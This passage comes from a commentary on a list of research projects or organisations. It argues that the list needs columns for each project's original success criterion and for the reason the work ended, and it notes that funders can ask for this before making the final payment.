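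To be useful for checking agendas, the list would need two more columns, one for the original success criterion and one for the reason the work ended. The reviewers may be reluctant to add them. The 2023 map assessed each organisation against a set of operational criteria, which the 2024 reviewers dropped as "clutter". The reviewers would also have to ask people why their projects had failed, and some of those people would rather not answer. Funders can insist more easily, because they can ask before making the final payment.
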